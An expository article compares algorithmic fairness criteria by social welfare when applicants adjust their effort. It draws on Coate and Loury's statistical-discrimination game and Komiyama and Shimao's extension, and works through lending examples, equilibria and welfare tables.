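# Comparing fairness criteria by social welfare when applicants respond to the firm's rule

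## Applicants, firms, fairness criteria and two ways to score them

Banks, employers and universities cannot see which applicants will succeed, so they rely on an informative but noisy signal, such as a credit score, a test result or the output of a trained classifier. When applicants come from groups with different histories, an institution can treat the groups equally in one respect and unequally in another. A fairness criterion specifies one respect in which the groups must be treated equally. Computer scientists have mostly compared these criteria by the gap each leaves between groups. Economists instead ask how much the applicants and the institution gain or lose in total, after applicants have adjusted their effort to the rule they face. The two methods can rank the same criteria differently.

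Suppose a lender has 200 applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. Some are qualified, meaning they have made the effort that lets them repay, for instance by clearing old debts and keeping a steady income. The rest would default. The qualification rate, the share of a group who are qualified, is 60% in group A and 40% in group B. The lender sees only each applicant's group and a score in one of five bands. It gains 1 unit on a loan to a qualified applicant and loses 2 on a loan to an unqualified one. To keep the arithmetic simple, it must accept or reject a whole band at a time. In this invented example, the applicants divide as follows.

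| Score band | A, qualified | A, unqualified | B, qualified | B, unqualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (highest) | 24 | 4 | 16 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| 1 | 3 | 20 | 5 | 37 |

Under the no-constraint rule, which economists often call laissez-faire, the lender can use group membership freely and sets the most profitable standard for each group. It accepts bands 4 and 5 from group A but only band 5 from group B, because band 4 in group B holds 10 qualified and 6 unqualified applicants and would lose it 2 units. Under the colour-blind rule, the lender must ignore group membership and apply one standard to everyone. Its best single cutoff accepts bands 4 and 5 from both groups.

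Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal acceptance rates in all groups. The lender wants to keep its 58 borrowers from group A, and it can match that number in group B only by accepting applicants down to band 2.

The remaining two criteria also take account of who is qualified. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) gave them their present names in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They use two rates. The true positive rate is the share of qualified applicants the lender accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants it accepts. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates in all groups, so people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. It sets no condition for people who would default. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates. The lender in the example can meet equalized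 odds only by accepting everyone, rejecting everyone, or restricting loans to band 5 in both groups.

| Rule | Bands accepted (A / B) | Acceptance rate (A / B) | True positive rate (A / B) | False positive rate (A / B) | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-constraint | 4–5 / 5 | 58% / 22% | 80% / 40% | 25% / 10% | 32 |
| Colour-blind | 4–5 / 4–5 | 58% / 38% | 80% / 65% | 25% / 20% | 30 |
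| Demographic parity | 4–5 / 2–5 | 58% / 58% | 80% / 88% | 25% / 38% | 17 |
| Equal opportunity | 4–5 / 3–5 | 58% / 48% | 80% / 80% | 25% / 27% | 28 |
| Equalized odds | 5 / 5 | 28% / 22% | 40% / 40% | 10% / 10% | 20 |

Hardt and colleagues applied the same five rules to a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, covering four racial groups. They assumed a lender that breaks even when 82% of its borrowers avoid default. The colour-blind rule kept 99.3% of the profit an unconstrained lender could make, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalized odds costs the lender more than equal opportunity because the scores predict default better for white applicants than for the other groups, and the lender may not use that extra accuracy. It has to classify everyone as poorly as the group that is hardest to predict, and in practice it needs a lottery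 for people in the middle of the score range. These percentages measure only the lender's profit, and they treat borrowers' behaviour as fixed.

The abbreviation "EO" has different meanings in these papers. It stands for equal opportunity in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) and for equalized odds in *Fairness Theatre* (2026), which uses "EOp" for equal opportunity. In *Comparing Fairness Criteria Based on Social Outcome*, Komiyama and Shimao (2018) proved that "EO", meaning equalized odds, leaves both groups equally qualified, but they point out that this guarantee does not carry over to equal opportunity.

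### Three gaps

The acceptance gap is the difference between two groups' acceptance rates, and the true positive rate gap is the same difference among qualified applicants only. Both describe the lender's decisions. The qualification gap is the difference between the groups' qualification rates, so it describes the applicants.

Under the no-constraint rule, the lender in the example leaves an acceptance gap of 36 percentage points and a true positive rate gap of 40. Equal opportunity closes the true positive rate gap and reduces the acceptance gap to 10 points. Demographic parity closes the acceptance gap but opens a true positive rate gap of 8 points in the other direction, so qualified people in group A become less likely to be accepted than those in the other group. Hardt and colleagues found the same pattern in the credit data. Black applicants who would not default had a much harder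 time qualifying for loans under the no-constraint and colour-blind rules, and demographic parity reversed that disadvantage.

The reason lies in a piece of bookkeeping which *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) sets out. For any group,

acceptance rate = qualification rate × true positive rate + (1 − qualification rate) × false positive rate.

Two groups can therefore have the same acceptance rate but different true positive rates. The formula also explains why the lender cannot normally satisfy every criterion at once. If it meets equalized odds, the acceptance gap equals the qualification gap multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates. In the example, that is 0.20 × 0.30, or 6 points, which matches the 28% and 22% in the last row. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) show in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*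 that the product is zero only if the groups are equally qualified or the two rates are equal. If the rates are equal, applicants who would default are as likely to be accepted as those who would repay, so the lender does no better than choosing at random.

The paper's example is a bank that screens 6,000 mortgage applications from experienced workers, a third of whom repay, and 2,000 from young workers, a tenth of whom repay. If the bank accepts 70% of good payers and 30% of defaulters in both groups, it accepts 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young. If it accepts 30% of each group, including 70% of the good payers in each, its false positive rate is 10% among the experienced and 26% among the young. All three rates match across the groups only if the bank accepts good payers and defaulters at the same rate, here 30%.

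A gap can also close without anyone in the weaker group being better off. Group B receives 22 loans in both the first and last rows of the lender's results. The true positive rate gap still falls from 40 points to zero, because the lender turns away 30 more people from group A, 24 of them qualified. Someone who scores rules by that gap alone will record this as a large improvement.

### When applicants respond

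All these figures assume a fixed number of qualified applicants. But people become qualified through effort, and they weigh that effort against what it will bring them. Under the no-constraint rule, becoming qualified raises the chance of a loan from 25% to 80% in group A, a gain of 55 percentage points, and from 10% to 40% in group B, a gain of 30. If becoming qualified takes the same effort in both groups, fewer people in group B will find it worthwhile. The low qualification rate that led the lender to set a strict standard for group B may then be partly a result of that standard.

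Changing the rule changes these rewards. At the cutoffs in the results above, demographic parity raises the reward for effort in group B from 30 points to 49. Equalized odds leaves it at 30 and cuts group A's from 55 to 30. A lender that accepted everyone in group B would give them no reward for effort. After any such change, a different number of people will qualify, the lender's old cutoffs will no longer suit its applicants, and the rates it started from will not hold.

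Economists analyse situations of this kind as games, in which several parties each make a choice and the best choice for one depends on what the others do. In an equilibrium, no party can do better by changing only its own choice. Here, that means the firm's standards are best for the firm given applicants' effort, and applicants' effort is best for them given those standards.

Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, describe the same state in terms of employers' beliefs. Employers set a standard for a group based on the share of its workers they believe are qualified. Workers respond to the standard, and exactly that share becomes qualified, so employers have no reason to change their belief. More than one belief can be self-confirming. Two groups with the same abilities and costs of effort can therefore end up in different equilibria,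 one with an easy standard and many qualified workers, the other with a strict standard and few. A single employer cannot change this by treating the second group better, because workers decide on their effort before they know which employer they will meet.

The effect of a fairness criterion then depends on where applicants and firms settle after it is introduced. Coate and Loury found that demographic parity forces employers to give up their negative beliefs under some conditions but not others. Employers who still think poorly of a group can meet the requirement by lowering the standard for it. Its members can then expect to succeed without acquiring the skills, so fewer of them make the effort, and the employers' low opinion proves correct. Coate and Loury say that such employers "patronize" the group, and the outcome is called a patronizing equilibrium. Komiyama and Shimao found a similar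 effect in a simulation of hiring based on American survey data. Demographic parity closed the acceptance gap, as it must, but the qualification gap grew from 9.8 points under the no-constraint rule to 12.8.

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, modelled a firm whose applicants can either improve or raise their scores without improving. Imposing demographic parity or equal opportunity could weaken a disadvantaged group's incentive to improve if the firm did not foresee these responses. A firm that foresaw them could meet the same criterion without weakening the incentive.

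Decisions can change a population even where nobody chooses an effort level. In the model of Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, borrowers who repay gain credit score and borrowers who default lose it. Demographic parity and equal opportunity can each raise the disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. Under a mild assumption, a lender with no fairness constraint never lowers it. The model takes the effect of a loan on a score as an input, so it cannot be used to predict how people would change their own behaviour. Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019) added that response in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, where individuals invest according to their expected gain and the institution keeps updating its rule. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility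 with Endogenous Behavior*, observe that much of the fairness literature still holds behaviour fixed.

### Where the question comes from

The game predates the names of the criteria. It comes from the theory of statistical discrimination, which explains how employers who don't dislike a group can still treat its members worse, because they use group membership to infer what they cannot observe. Economists usually cite two founding papers together, by Edmund Phelps in 1972 and Kenneth Arrow in 1973, but Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, stress that the two had different explanations. Phelps started with a group that was already less productive on average or had noisier signals. Arrow assumed no initial difference and showed that employers' expectations could produce one by affecting workers' decisions about whether to acquire skills.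 Coate and Loury built on Arrow's work to study whether a temporary programme of affirmative action could bring lasting gains. They represented affirmative action as a requirement to assign both groups to the better job at the same rate, which is now called demographic parity.

The criteria are older than their use in machine learning. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, traced them to American research on educational and employment tests after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates in 1973, and in 1976 Petersen and Novick considered the condition that Hardt and colleagues would later call equalized odds. Petersen and Novick did not recommend it. They thought parity between groups could sanction the discrimination it was meant to correct, and they wanted selection rules to maximize expected utility, with a high value on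 reducing disadvantage. Research on formal definitions of test fairness faded soon afterwards, without agreement on which to use.

Machine-learning researchers ran into the same disagreement forty years later. Komiyama and Shimao complained that the field had no common measure for comparing its fairness criteria and had paid little attention to how they affect people. They took Coate and Loury's game, replaced the abstract test with a trained classifier's score, and imposed the colour-blind rule, demographic parity and equalized odds on the firm in turn. For each rule, they reported the qualification gap at equilibrium and social welfare, which is the firm's gains and losses plus applicants' benefits minus their effort costs, averaged over all applicants. Equalized odds produced the smallest qualification gap but the lowest social welfare.

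Others have since argued for judging by welfare without adopting that particular sum. In *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024) object that parity measures disregard what a decision is worth to the people it affects. They examined which selections rank best under alpha fairness, a family of welfare functions. In some conditions the best selection satisfied demographic parity or equalized odds, but frequently it satisfied neither.

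## How applicants' effort and the firm's standards determine each other

Suppose that in each group in the lender example, the cost of effort is spread evenly from zero to the full value of a loan. The no-constraint rule, with its rewards of 55 and 30 percentage points, would then lead 55% of group A and 30% of group B to become qualified, instead of the 60% and 40% on which the lender based its cutoffs. Finding rates that last requires working out how applicants respond to a standard and how the firm responds to a qualification rate, then looking for a standard and a rate that each lead to the other. The game that Coate and Loury devised and Komiyama and Shimao adapted serves this purpose.

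### The order of moves

Komiyama and Shimao's game has one firm and so many applicants that no single applicant affects the totals. It runs in five steps.

1. Each applicant learns the cost, *c*, of becoming qualified. Costs differ from person to person.
2. Each applicant decides whether to make the effort. It is all or nothing, and applicants bear the cost whether or not the firm later accepts them.
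3. The firm sees each applicant's group and a signal, θ. It never sees the effort itself.
4. The firm accepts or rejects each applicant.
5. Both sides receive their payoffs. Acceptance is worth ω to any applicant, qualified or not. The firm gains *v_q* if it accepts a qualified applicant and loses *v_u* if it accepts an unqualified one. Rejection brings both sides zero.

In Coate and Loury's original model, many identical employers each meet workers at random and assign them either to a demanding, better-paid task or to a simple one that anybody can do. Assignment to the simple task corresponds to rejection. Effort means working hard at school or developing good work habits, and the signal may come from a test, an interview or a trial period. Both groups earn the same wage for the same work because Coate and Loury assume that equal-pay laws require it.

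Both versions assume that higher signals are more typical of qualified applicants compared with unqualified ones. If *f_q*(θ) and *f_u*(θ) measure how common a signal θ is among qualified and unqualified applicants, the ratio *f_q*(θ)/*f_u*(θ) must rise with θ, which economists call the monotone likelihood ratio property. It lets the firm use a simple cutoff, since anyone above the cutoff is at least as good a prospect as anyone below it. Fang and Moro point out that the assumption does not make the model less general. If middling test scores were more typical of qualified people than top scores were, one could relabel the scores in order of their likelihood ratios, and the property would hold.

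A test with only three results is enough to show how the game works, and the same example will serve for later comparisons.

| Test result | Share of qualified applicants | Share of unqualified applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 40% | 0% |
| Unclear | 60% | 30% |
| Fail | 0% | 70% |

Only qualified applicants can pass, and only unqualified ones can fail. Qualified applicants are twice as likely as unqualified ones to get an unclear result. Let acceptance be worth ω = 1 to an applicant, and let the firm gain 1 from accepting a qualified applicant and lose 2 from accepting an unqualified one. Effort costs are uniform from 0 to 1, so 10% of applicants have a cost below 0.1, 40% below 0.4, and so on.

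### When effort is worthwhile

An applicant who makes the effort gets in with a probability equal to the true positive rate, so the expected payoff is ω × true positive rate − *c*. An applicant who makes no effort still gets in with a probability equal to the false positive rate, for an expected payoff of ω × false positive rate. The effort is therefore worthwhile if

*c* < ω × (true positive rate − false positive rate).

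Liu and colleagues' 2019 paper on rational investment gives the condition in this form. The right-hand side is the reward for effort, and the group's qualification rate is the share of its members whose cost is below that reward. If costs are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, the rate equals the reward, as long as the reward is no more than 1.

The firm in the example has four possible cutoffs.

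| The firm accepts | True positive rate | False positive rate | Reward for effort | Share who qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| Passes and unclear results | 100% | 30% | 0.7 | 70% |
| Passes only | 40% | 0% | 0.4 | 40% |
| No one | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Effort is low at both ends of the table, for different reasons. When the firm accepts nearly everyone, applicants would probably get in without effort. If it accepts 98% of the unqualified, effort can raise anyone's chances by at most 2 percentage points. Applicants to a firm that accepts hardly anyone have poor chances even if they make the effort. If it accepts 3% of the qualified, effort can add at most 3 points.

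The reward for effort is greatest at an intermediate standard. Raising the cutoff increases the reward as long as it shuts out a larger share of unqualified applicants than of qualified ones, because the difference between the true and false positive rates grows. Once the cutoff passes the signal that is equally common among qualified and unqualified applicants, where *f_q* = *f_u*, raising it further shuts out a larger share of the qualified, and the reward shrinks.

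### When the firm accepts

The firm cannot read an applicant's signal properly without some idea of how many people in the group are qualified. If it thinks the qualification rate is π, then by Bayes' rule the probability that an applicant with signal θ is qualified is

*p* = π*f_q*(θ) / [π*f_q*(θ) + (1 − π)*f_u*(θ)].

Accepting this applicant brings an expected gain of *p* × *v_q* and an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *v_u*. The firm accepts if the gain is at least as large as the loss, which means *p* must be at least *v_u*/(*v_q* + *v_u*). Komiyama and Shimao's article has a plus sign where the loss should be subtracted, but the threshold formula that follows is correct.

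With a gain of 1 from accepting a qualified applicant and a loss of 2 from accepting an unqualified one, the firm accepts an applicant only if the probability that they are qualified is at least two-thirds. It accepts everyone who passes the test and rejects everyone who fails. Its decision on unclear results depends on the group. In a group with qualification rate π, a share 0.6π of applicants are qualified and get unclear results, and a share 0.3(1 − π) are unqualified and get unclear results. Accepting them all gains 0.6π and loses 2 × 0.3(1 − π), so the firm accepts them if π is at least 50%. A higher qualification rate therefore leads the firm to set a lower standard, although the test and the payoffs are the same.

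### Two rates that confirm themselves

In an equilibrium, the firm's standard must produce the qualification rate that makes the standard worthwhile. Two of the four cutoffs meet this condition. The table shows what the firm finds among 100 applicants in each case.

| | Accepts passes and unclear results | Accepts passes only |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 70 | 40 |
| Passes | 28 | 16 |
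| Unclear results, qualified | 42 | 24 |
| Unclear results, unqualified | 9 | 18 |
| Fails | 21 | 42 |
| Firm's net gain if it accepts the unclear results | 42 − 18 = +24 | 24 − 36 = −12 |
| Applicants the firm accepts | 79 | 16 |

Suppose applicants expect the firm to accept unclear results. Someone with an effort cost of 0.5 who makes the effort is sure to be accepted and gets a payoff of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Without the effort, the expected payoff is 0.3. This person therefore becomes qualified, and so does everyone else with a cost below 0.7. The firm then finds 42 qualified people among the 51 with unclear results, or 82%, well above the two-thirds it needs to accept them. It would give up 24 units by rejecting everyone with an unclear result.

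Suppose instead that applicants expect the firm to accept only passes. The same person would now give up 0.5 for a 40% chance of gaining 1, so is better off making no effort. Only people whose effort costs are below 0.4 become qualified. Of the 42 applicants with unclear results, 24 are qualified, or 57%. The firm still rejects all 42, because it loses twice as much from a failure as it gains from a success.

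The two equilibria differ only in the behaviour of the 30% of applicants whose costs lie between 0.4 and 0.7. These applicants make the effort only if they expect the lower standard, and in either case their choice justifies the standard they expected. The firm and the applicants as a whole are better off with the 70% rate.

There is one more balance point, where exactly 50% of the group qualifies. The firm then neither gains nor loses by accepting unclear results, and if it accepts one in three of them at random, the reward for effort is 0.5. This balance is fragile because if slightly more than half the group qualified, the firm would want to accept every unclear result, and the reward would jump to 0.7.

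Both equilibria exist across a range of payoffs. With this test and these costs, the firm's loss on an unqualified applicant can be anywhere between about 1.33 and 4.67 times its gain on a qualified one. If the loss is smaller, the firm accepts unclear results even in a group where only 40% are qualified, so the lower rate cannot last. If the loss is larger, the firm rejects unclear results even in a group where 70% are qualified, so the higher rate cannot last.

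The firm here treats the number of qualified applicants as fixed. A firm at the 40% rate expects to lose 12 units on unclear results, and it ignores the extra people who would qualify if they could count on a lower standard. *Classification in Equilibrium* (2025) calls such equilibria Cournot-style, meaning that the rule and behaviour are consistent with each other, and contrasts them with models in which the rule's designer anticipates the response. *Learning In Reverse Causal Strategic Environments With Ramifications on Two Sided Markets* (2024) observes that research on labour markets has generally assumed that employers only react to workers' effort. Firms that plan ahead can reach different outcomes, which matters later for the ranking of fairness criteria.

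### The two curves

With a finely graded signal, the same reasoning gives two curves on a graph. The horizontal axis shows the firm's cutoff, from accepting everyone on the left to accepting no one on the right, and the vertical axis shows the group's qualification rate.

The firm's curve pairs each cutoff with the qualification rate at which that cutoff is most profitable. At the best cutoff the firm exactly breaks even on an applicant whose signal lies right at the line. If *r* stands for *v_q*/*v_u* and φ(θ) for *f_u*(θ)/*f_q*(θ), this condition works out as

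π = φ(θ) / [*r* + φ(θ)].

Because φ falls as the signal rises, the curve slopes downwards. A very low cutoff is justified only when almost everyone in the group is qualified.

The applicants' curve pairs each cutoff with the share of people who then find effort worthwhile. Let *F_q*(θ) and *F_u*(θ) be the shares of qualified and unqualified applicants whose signals fall below θ. A cutoff at θ gives a true positive rate of 1 − *F_q*(θ) and a false positive rate of 1 − *F_u*(θ), so the reward is ω[*F_u*(θ) − *F_q*(θ)]. The curve is

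π = *G*(ω[*F_u*(θ) − *F_q*(θ)]),

where *G* gives the share of people with costs up to a certain amount. The curve has the shape of a hump, with a qualification rate of zero at both ends.

Every point where the curves meet is an equilibrium. Coate and Loury proved that if the hump rises above the firm's curve at any cutoff, the curves cross at least twice at qualification rates above zero. No applicant makes the effort at either the lowest or the highest cutoff. At the far left, however, the firm would need nearly everyone to be qualified, and at the far right it would still need some qualified applicants before it accepted even the best signals. The firm's curve therefore lies above the hump at both ends. If it lies below the hump at some point in between, the curves must cross at least once on each side of that point, because both are continuous. The hump rises above the firm's curve somewhere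 whenever acceptance is valuable enough to applicants, or the firm's gain on a qualified applicant is large enough compared with its loss on an unqualified one.

To the right of the hump's peak, the two responses reinforce each other. When more applicants are qualified, the firm lowers its cutoff, which increases the reward for effort. To the left of the peak, a lower cutoff reduces the reward and so discourages effort. This matters when a fairness criterion forces the firm to lower its cutoff for one group.

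Under Coate and Loury's assumptions, there is also an equilibrium in which no one makes any effort and the firm accepts no one. If even the best signal leaves some doubt, a firm that believes a group has no qualified members has no reason to accept any of them, so they have no reason to make the effort. The three-result test excludes this equilibrium because a pass proves that an applicant is qualified, so the firm would accept anyone who passed.

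Two crossings are possible but not inevitable. Fang and Moro explain how to construct them. For any cutoff, one can calculate the qualification rate at which the firm would want it and the reward it gives applicants. The cutoff belongs to an equilibrium if exactly that share of people have costs below the reward. A second cutoff can be made part of an equilibrium in the same way, provided that the equilibrium with more qualified people also has the larger reward. Whether both equilibria exist therefore depends on how many people have costs between the two rewards, which is difficult to observe. Liu and colleagues extended the result from a single score to any set of observable features and any type of decision rule, and showed that a suitable distribution of costs can produce any number of stable equilibria.

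Their paper also shows that the problem disappears if the firm has a rule that classifies everyone correctly. Only one equilibrium then has any qualified people in it, and in that equilibrium everyone whose cost is below ω makes the effort. In the running example that would be nearly the whole group, compared with 70% at the better of the two equilibria. The firm has a reason to consider the group's qualification rate only when the signal is noisy, because a perfect test shows whether each applicant is qualified.

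### Coate and Loury's own illustration

The running example is a special case of one in Coate and Loury's article. In their example, the signal runs from 0 to 1. Qualified workers' signals are uniform between a lower mark and 1, and unqualified workers' signals are uniform between 0 and a higher mark. Every signal where the two ranges overlap gives the employer the same information, so the test in effect has three results. Setting the marks at 7/12 and 5/6 gives the percentages used above.

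Coate and Loury call an employer "liberal" towards a group if it gives workers with unclear results the benefit of the doubt, and "conservative" if it does not. Let *p_q* and *p_u* be the probabilities that a qualified and an unqualified worker get an unclear result. If the cost of qualifying is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, a liberal policy leads a share ω(1 − *p_u*) of the group to qualify, and a conservative policy a share ω(1 − *p_q*). Both policies can last if the employer's break-even rate lies between these two shares. In the running example, the shares are 0.7 and 0.4, and the break-even rate is 0.5.

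The difference between the two qualification rates is ω(*p_q* − *p_u*). Two equilibria of this kind can therefore exist only if the test gives unclear results more often for qualified people than for unqualified people. If unclear results were equally common for both, accepting people with those results would raise everyone's chances by the same amount and would not increase the reward for effort.

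The numbers Coate and Loury suggest for their illustration produce a much smaller difference. In their test, 30% of qualified and 20% of unqualified workers get an unclear result, and the employer's gain is two-thirds of its loss, which again puts the break-even rate at 50%. Both equilibria then exist only if ω is between 0.625 and about 0.714. At ω = 0.7, the qualification rates are 56% and 49%. The running example's 30-point gap makes the mechanism easy to see, but it does not show how large such gaps are in practice. Coate and Loury used the illustration mainly to study demographic parity, and their patronizing equilibrium appears in that analysis.

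### How identical groups come to differ

Suppose groups A and B have the same costs, take the same test and value acceptance equally. If the firm accepts applicants with unclear test results from A but not from B, 70% of A and 40% of B become qualified. The firm is then right to believe that members of B are less likely to be qualified, and members of B are right to expect strict treatment. An applicant with an unclear result has an 82% chance of being qualified if they belong to A and a 57% chance if they belong to B. Data on these applicants would show that group membership predicts success even when the test result is held constant.

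Coate and Loury stress that people could easily misread such evidence. It would be wrong to attribute B's lower rate to an inherent limitation, since the groups began as equals and group membership carries information only because employers expect it to. Yet the equilibrium does not depend on this mistake. Even employers who understood the whole mechanism would lose money by accepting B applicants with unclear results, as long as B's members expected strict treatment.

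Members of B cannot improve their position by acting alone either. Someone in B with a cost of 0.5 who made the effort would have only a 40% chance of acceptance and would lose 0.1 on average. Fang and Moro attribute this to an informational externality: each person who becomes qualified slightly improves the firm's opinion of everyone in the group, but receives almost none of that benefit. Economists call this a coordination failure, because the group could reach the 70% rate if enough members changed course together and the firm changed with them.

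Onuchic (2022), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, emphasizes that the two groups do not interact in this game and that their interests do not conflict. Each group plays separately against the firm, so group A would lose nothing if group B succeeded. This result depends on some strong simplifications, including a fixed wage and a firm that can accept as many people as it likes.

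Since the groups start out identical, a gap between them can arise only if the game has more than one equilibrium. *Statistical Discrimination in Ratings-Guided Markets* (2020) uses this point to distinguish Coate and Loury's mechanism from its own. In Coate and Loury's game, people make less effort because they expect future discrimination. In a market that runs on customer ratings, past discrimination can put a group at a disadvantage, because buyers find a good rating less convincing when the seller belongs to a group that buyers have avoided.

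Komiyama and Shimao drop the assumption that the groups are identical and let the signal work differently in each, so a gap can arise in a second way. Suppose the test is less accurate for group B, so that 20% of its qualified members pass and 80% get an unclear result, while 60% of its unqualified members get an unclear result and 40% fail. The firm would then accept B's unclear results only if at least 60% of B were qualified, but even if it did accept them, only 40% would qualify. B's only remaining equilibrium has a qualification rate of 20%. A change of expectations could not raise that rate, so B would need a better test or lower costs of effort. Whether or not the test works equally well for both groups, a firm's records might show that one group is less qualified and faces a stricter standard, but a change of expectations could close the gap only if the test does work equally well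 for both.

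## How social welfare is counted

The firm and the applicants both do better at the 70% equilibrium than at the 40% one. Measuring how much better, and comparing rules that help one side and hurt the other, requires adding up each side's gains and losses. The following account does this for 100 applicants who take the three-result test, using Komiyama and Shimao's definition of social welfare.

| | 70% qualified | 40% qualified |
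|---|---|---|
| Firm's gain on qualified applicants it accepts | 70 | 16 |
| Firm's loss on unqualified applicants it accepts | −18 | 0 |
| Applicants' benefit from acceptance | 79 | 16 |
| Applicants' effort costs | −24.5 | −8 |
| **Social welfare** | **106.5** | **24** |

The 70 people who qualify in the first column have costs spread evenly between 0 and 0.7, with an average of 0.35 and a total of 24.5. At the higher rate, the gains per applicant are 0.52 for the firm and 0.545 for applicants, for a total of 1.065. At the lower rate, they are 0.16 for the firm and 0.08 for applicants, for a total of 0.24.

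If TP and FP stand for the true and false positive rates, welfare per member of a group is

*W* = π × TP × (*v_q* + ω) + (1 − π) × FP × (ω − *v_u*) − *C*,

where *C* is the total effort cost divided by the number of people in the group:

*C* = ∫ *c* *g*(*c*) d*c*, taken from 0 to ω(TP − FP).

Here *g*(*c*) measures how common a cost of *c* is, and the upper limit is the reward for effort. When the firm accepts an unqualified applicant, the applicant gains ω and the firm loses *v_u*, which lowers welfare by 1 in the running example.

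Welfare for the whole population is the average of the groups' figures, weighted by group size. If A is at the 70% equilibrium and B at the 40% one, welfare is 0.65 per applicant when the groups are equally large and 0.90 when A makes up 80% of applicants. In the second case, moving B to the 70% equilibrium would add 0.825 for each member of B, but only 0.165 per applicant overall. A loss of slightly more than 0.2 for each member of A would cancel that gain.

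Komiyama and Shimao's article prints the cost integral with a plus sign, as if effort were a benefit, although their proof treats it as a cost to applicants. Using the printed formula would overstate welfare by twice the total effort cost, which would favour rules that lead people to make more effort.

The paper's published results show that it did not calculate welfare this way. In its simulation, acceptance is worth $6,036 to an applicant, and the firm gains $6,457 from accepting a qualified one. The firm's profit under the no-constraint rule is $1,614 per applicant. To earn that much, it must accept enough qualified people to bring applicants' average benefit to at least $1,509, so welfare before effort costs would be at least $3,123 per applicant. The paper reports $2,339, so it must have subtracted effort costs, the only costs not already included.

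The amount Komiyama and Shimao subtracted is slightly too large for an exact equilibrium. Because costs are uniform from zero, the average cost for people who qualify is at most half their expected benefit from acceptance. The firm's profit can therefore be at most 2.14 times applicants' net gain, but the reported ratio is 2.23. The difference may arise because they smoothed the firm's curve and looked for crossings on a grid of cutoffs.

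### When more qualified people means more welfare

Komiyama and Shimao's Theorem 1 says that if a single group has more than one equilibrium when the firm is under no constraint, the equilibrium with more qualified people has higher welfare. Coate and Loury had already given a short argument for a stronger result, that both the firm and the applicants are better off in that equilibrium.

Suppose the firm kept the strict standard of the 40% equilibrium but 70% of applicants were qualified. It would still accept only those who pass, but more would pass, so its profit per applicant would rise from 0.16 to 0.28. Under any given standard, the firm earns more from a better-qualified group. If it then switches to the standard that suits the higher rate, its profit rises to 0.52.

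Applicants gain because the firm's best standard is lower when more of them are qualified. A lower standard improves everyone's chance of acceptance, with or without effort, so applicants would be better off even if their behavior stayed the same. Someone with an effort cost of 0.2 qualifies in both equilibria, and their expected payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Someone with a cost of 0.9 never makes the effort, but their chance of acceptance still rises from zero to 30%.

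Since everyone gains, the ranking is the same however one weighs the firm against applicants or one applicant against another. But both steps of the argument require the firm to be free to choose its standard. Coate and Loury describe an employer under demographic parity as acting as if it paid a tax on every acceptance from one group and received a subsidy on every acceptance from the other. Such an employer no longer breaks even on applicants at the cutoff, so its standard for a group is not the most profitable one for that group's qualification rate. A group can then have both a lower standard and a lower qualification rate.

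If a regulator made the firm accept everyone with an unclear result and 45% of those who fail, unqualified applicants would have a 61.5% chance of acceptance and qualified applicants would always be accepted. The reward for effort would therefore be 0.385, and 38.5% of the group would qualify. Fewer applicants would qualify than in the strict equilibrium, but welfare would be higher, at 0.318 per applicant instead of 0.24. Applicants would gain 0.689 on average, and the firm would lose 0.371 per applicant. When the firm is constrained, the welfare of two outcomes therefore cannot be compared by qualification rate alone, and total welfare has to be calculated for each rule.

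### Whose gains enter the sum

The following table compares this forced rule with three simpler ones, for 100 applicants whose effort has adjusted to the rule.

| The firm accepts | Qualified | Firm's net gain | Applicants' net gain | Social welfare | Qualified people accepted | All people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | −200 | 100 | −100 | 0 | 100 |
| Passes, unclear results and 45% of fails | 38.5 | −37.1 | 68.9 | 31.8 | 38.5 | 76.3 |
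| Passes and unclear results | 70 | 52 | 54.5 | 106.5 | 70 | 79 |
| Passes only | 40 | 16 | 8 | 24 | 16 | 16 |

If social welfare excludes the firm's profit, on the grounds that a fairness policy exists to benefit applicants, the best rule is to accept everyone. Applicants then get the full benefit of acceptance without making any effort, but the firm loses 2 units on each of them. No lender or employer could survive such losses, so a welfare measure that excludes profit needs some other limit on how many applicants the firm accepts.

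Wages are another reason to count both workers and employers. In Coate and Loury's model, each side's payoff from the better job already reflects the wage. If the wage were higher and nobody changed their behaviour, workers would gain exactly what employers lost, and total welfare would stay the same. Counting only workers would make the higher wage look like a gain for society. Coate and Loury hold wages fixed, but Onuchic notes that Moro and Norman later let wages respond, which makes the pay offered to one group depend on the other. In such a model, one cannot calculate each group's welfare separately and then average the results.

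Adding the firm's gains to applicants' gains also requires a common unit, which cannot be inferred from how the two sides behave. If acceptance and effort both mattered ten times as much to applicants, everyone would still make the same decisions. Zhu (2023), in *Interventions Against Machine-Assisted Statistical Discrimination*, can therefore set the value of acceptance at 1 when studying which equilibria exist. But the choice of unit can affect a welfare comparison. If a unit of applicants' gains counted for more than about 5.5 units of profit, accepting everyone would again have the highest total in the table.

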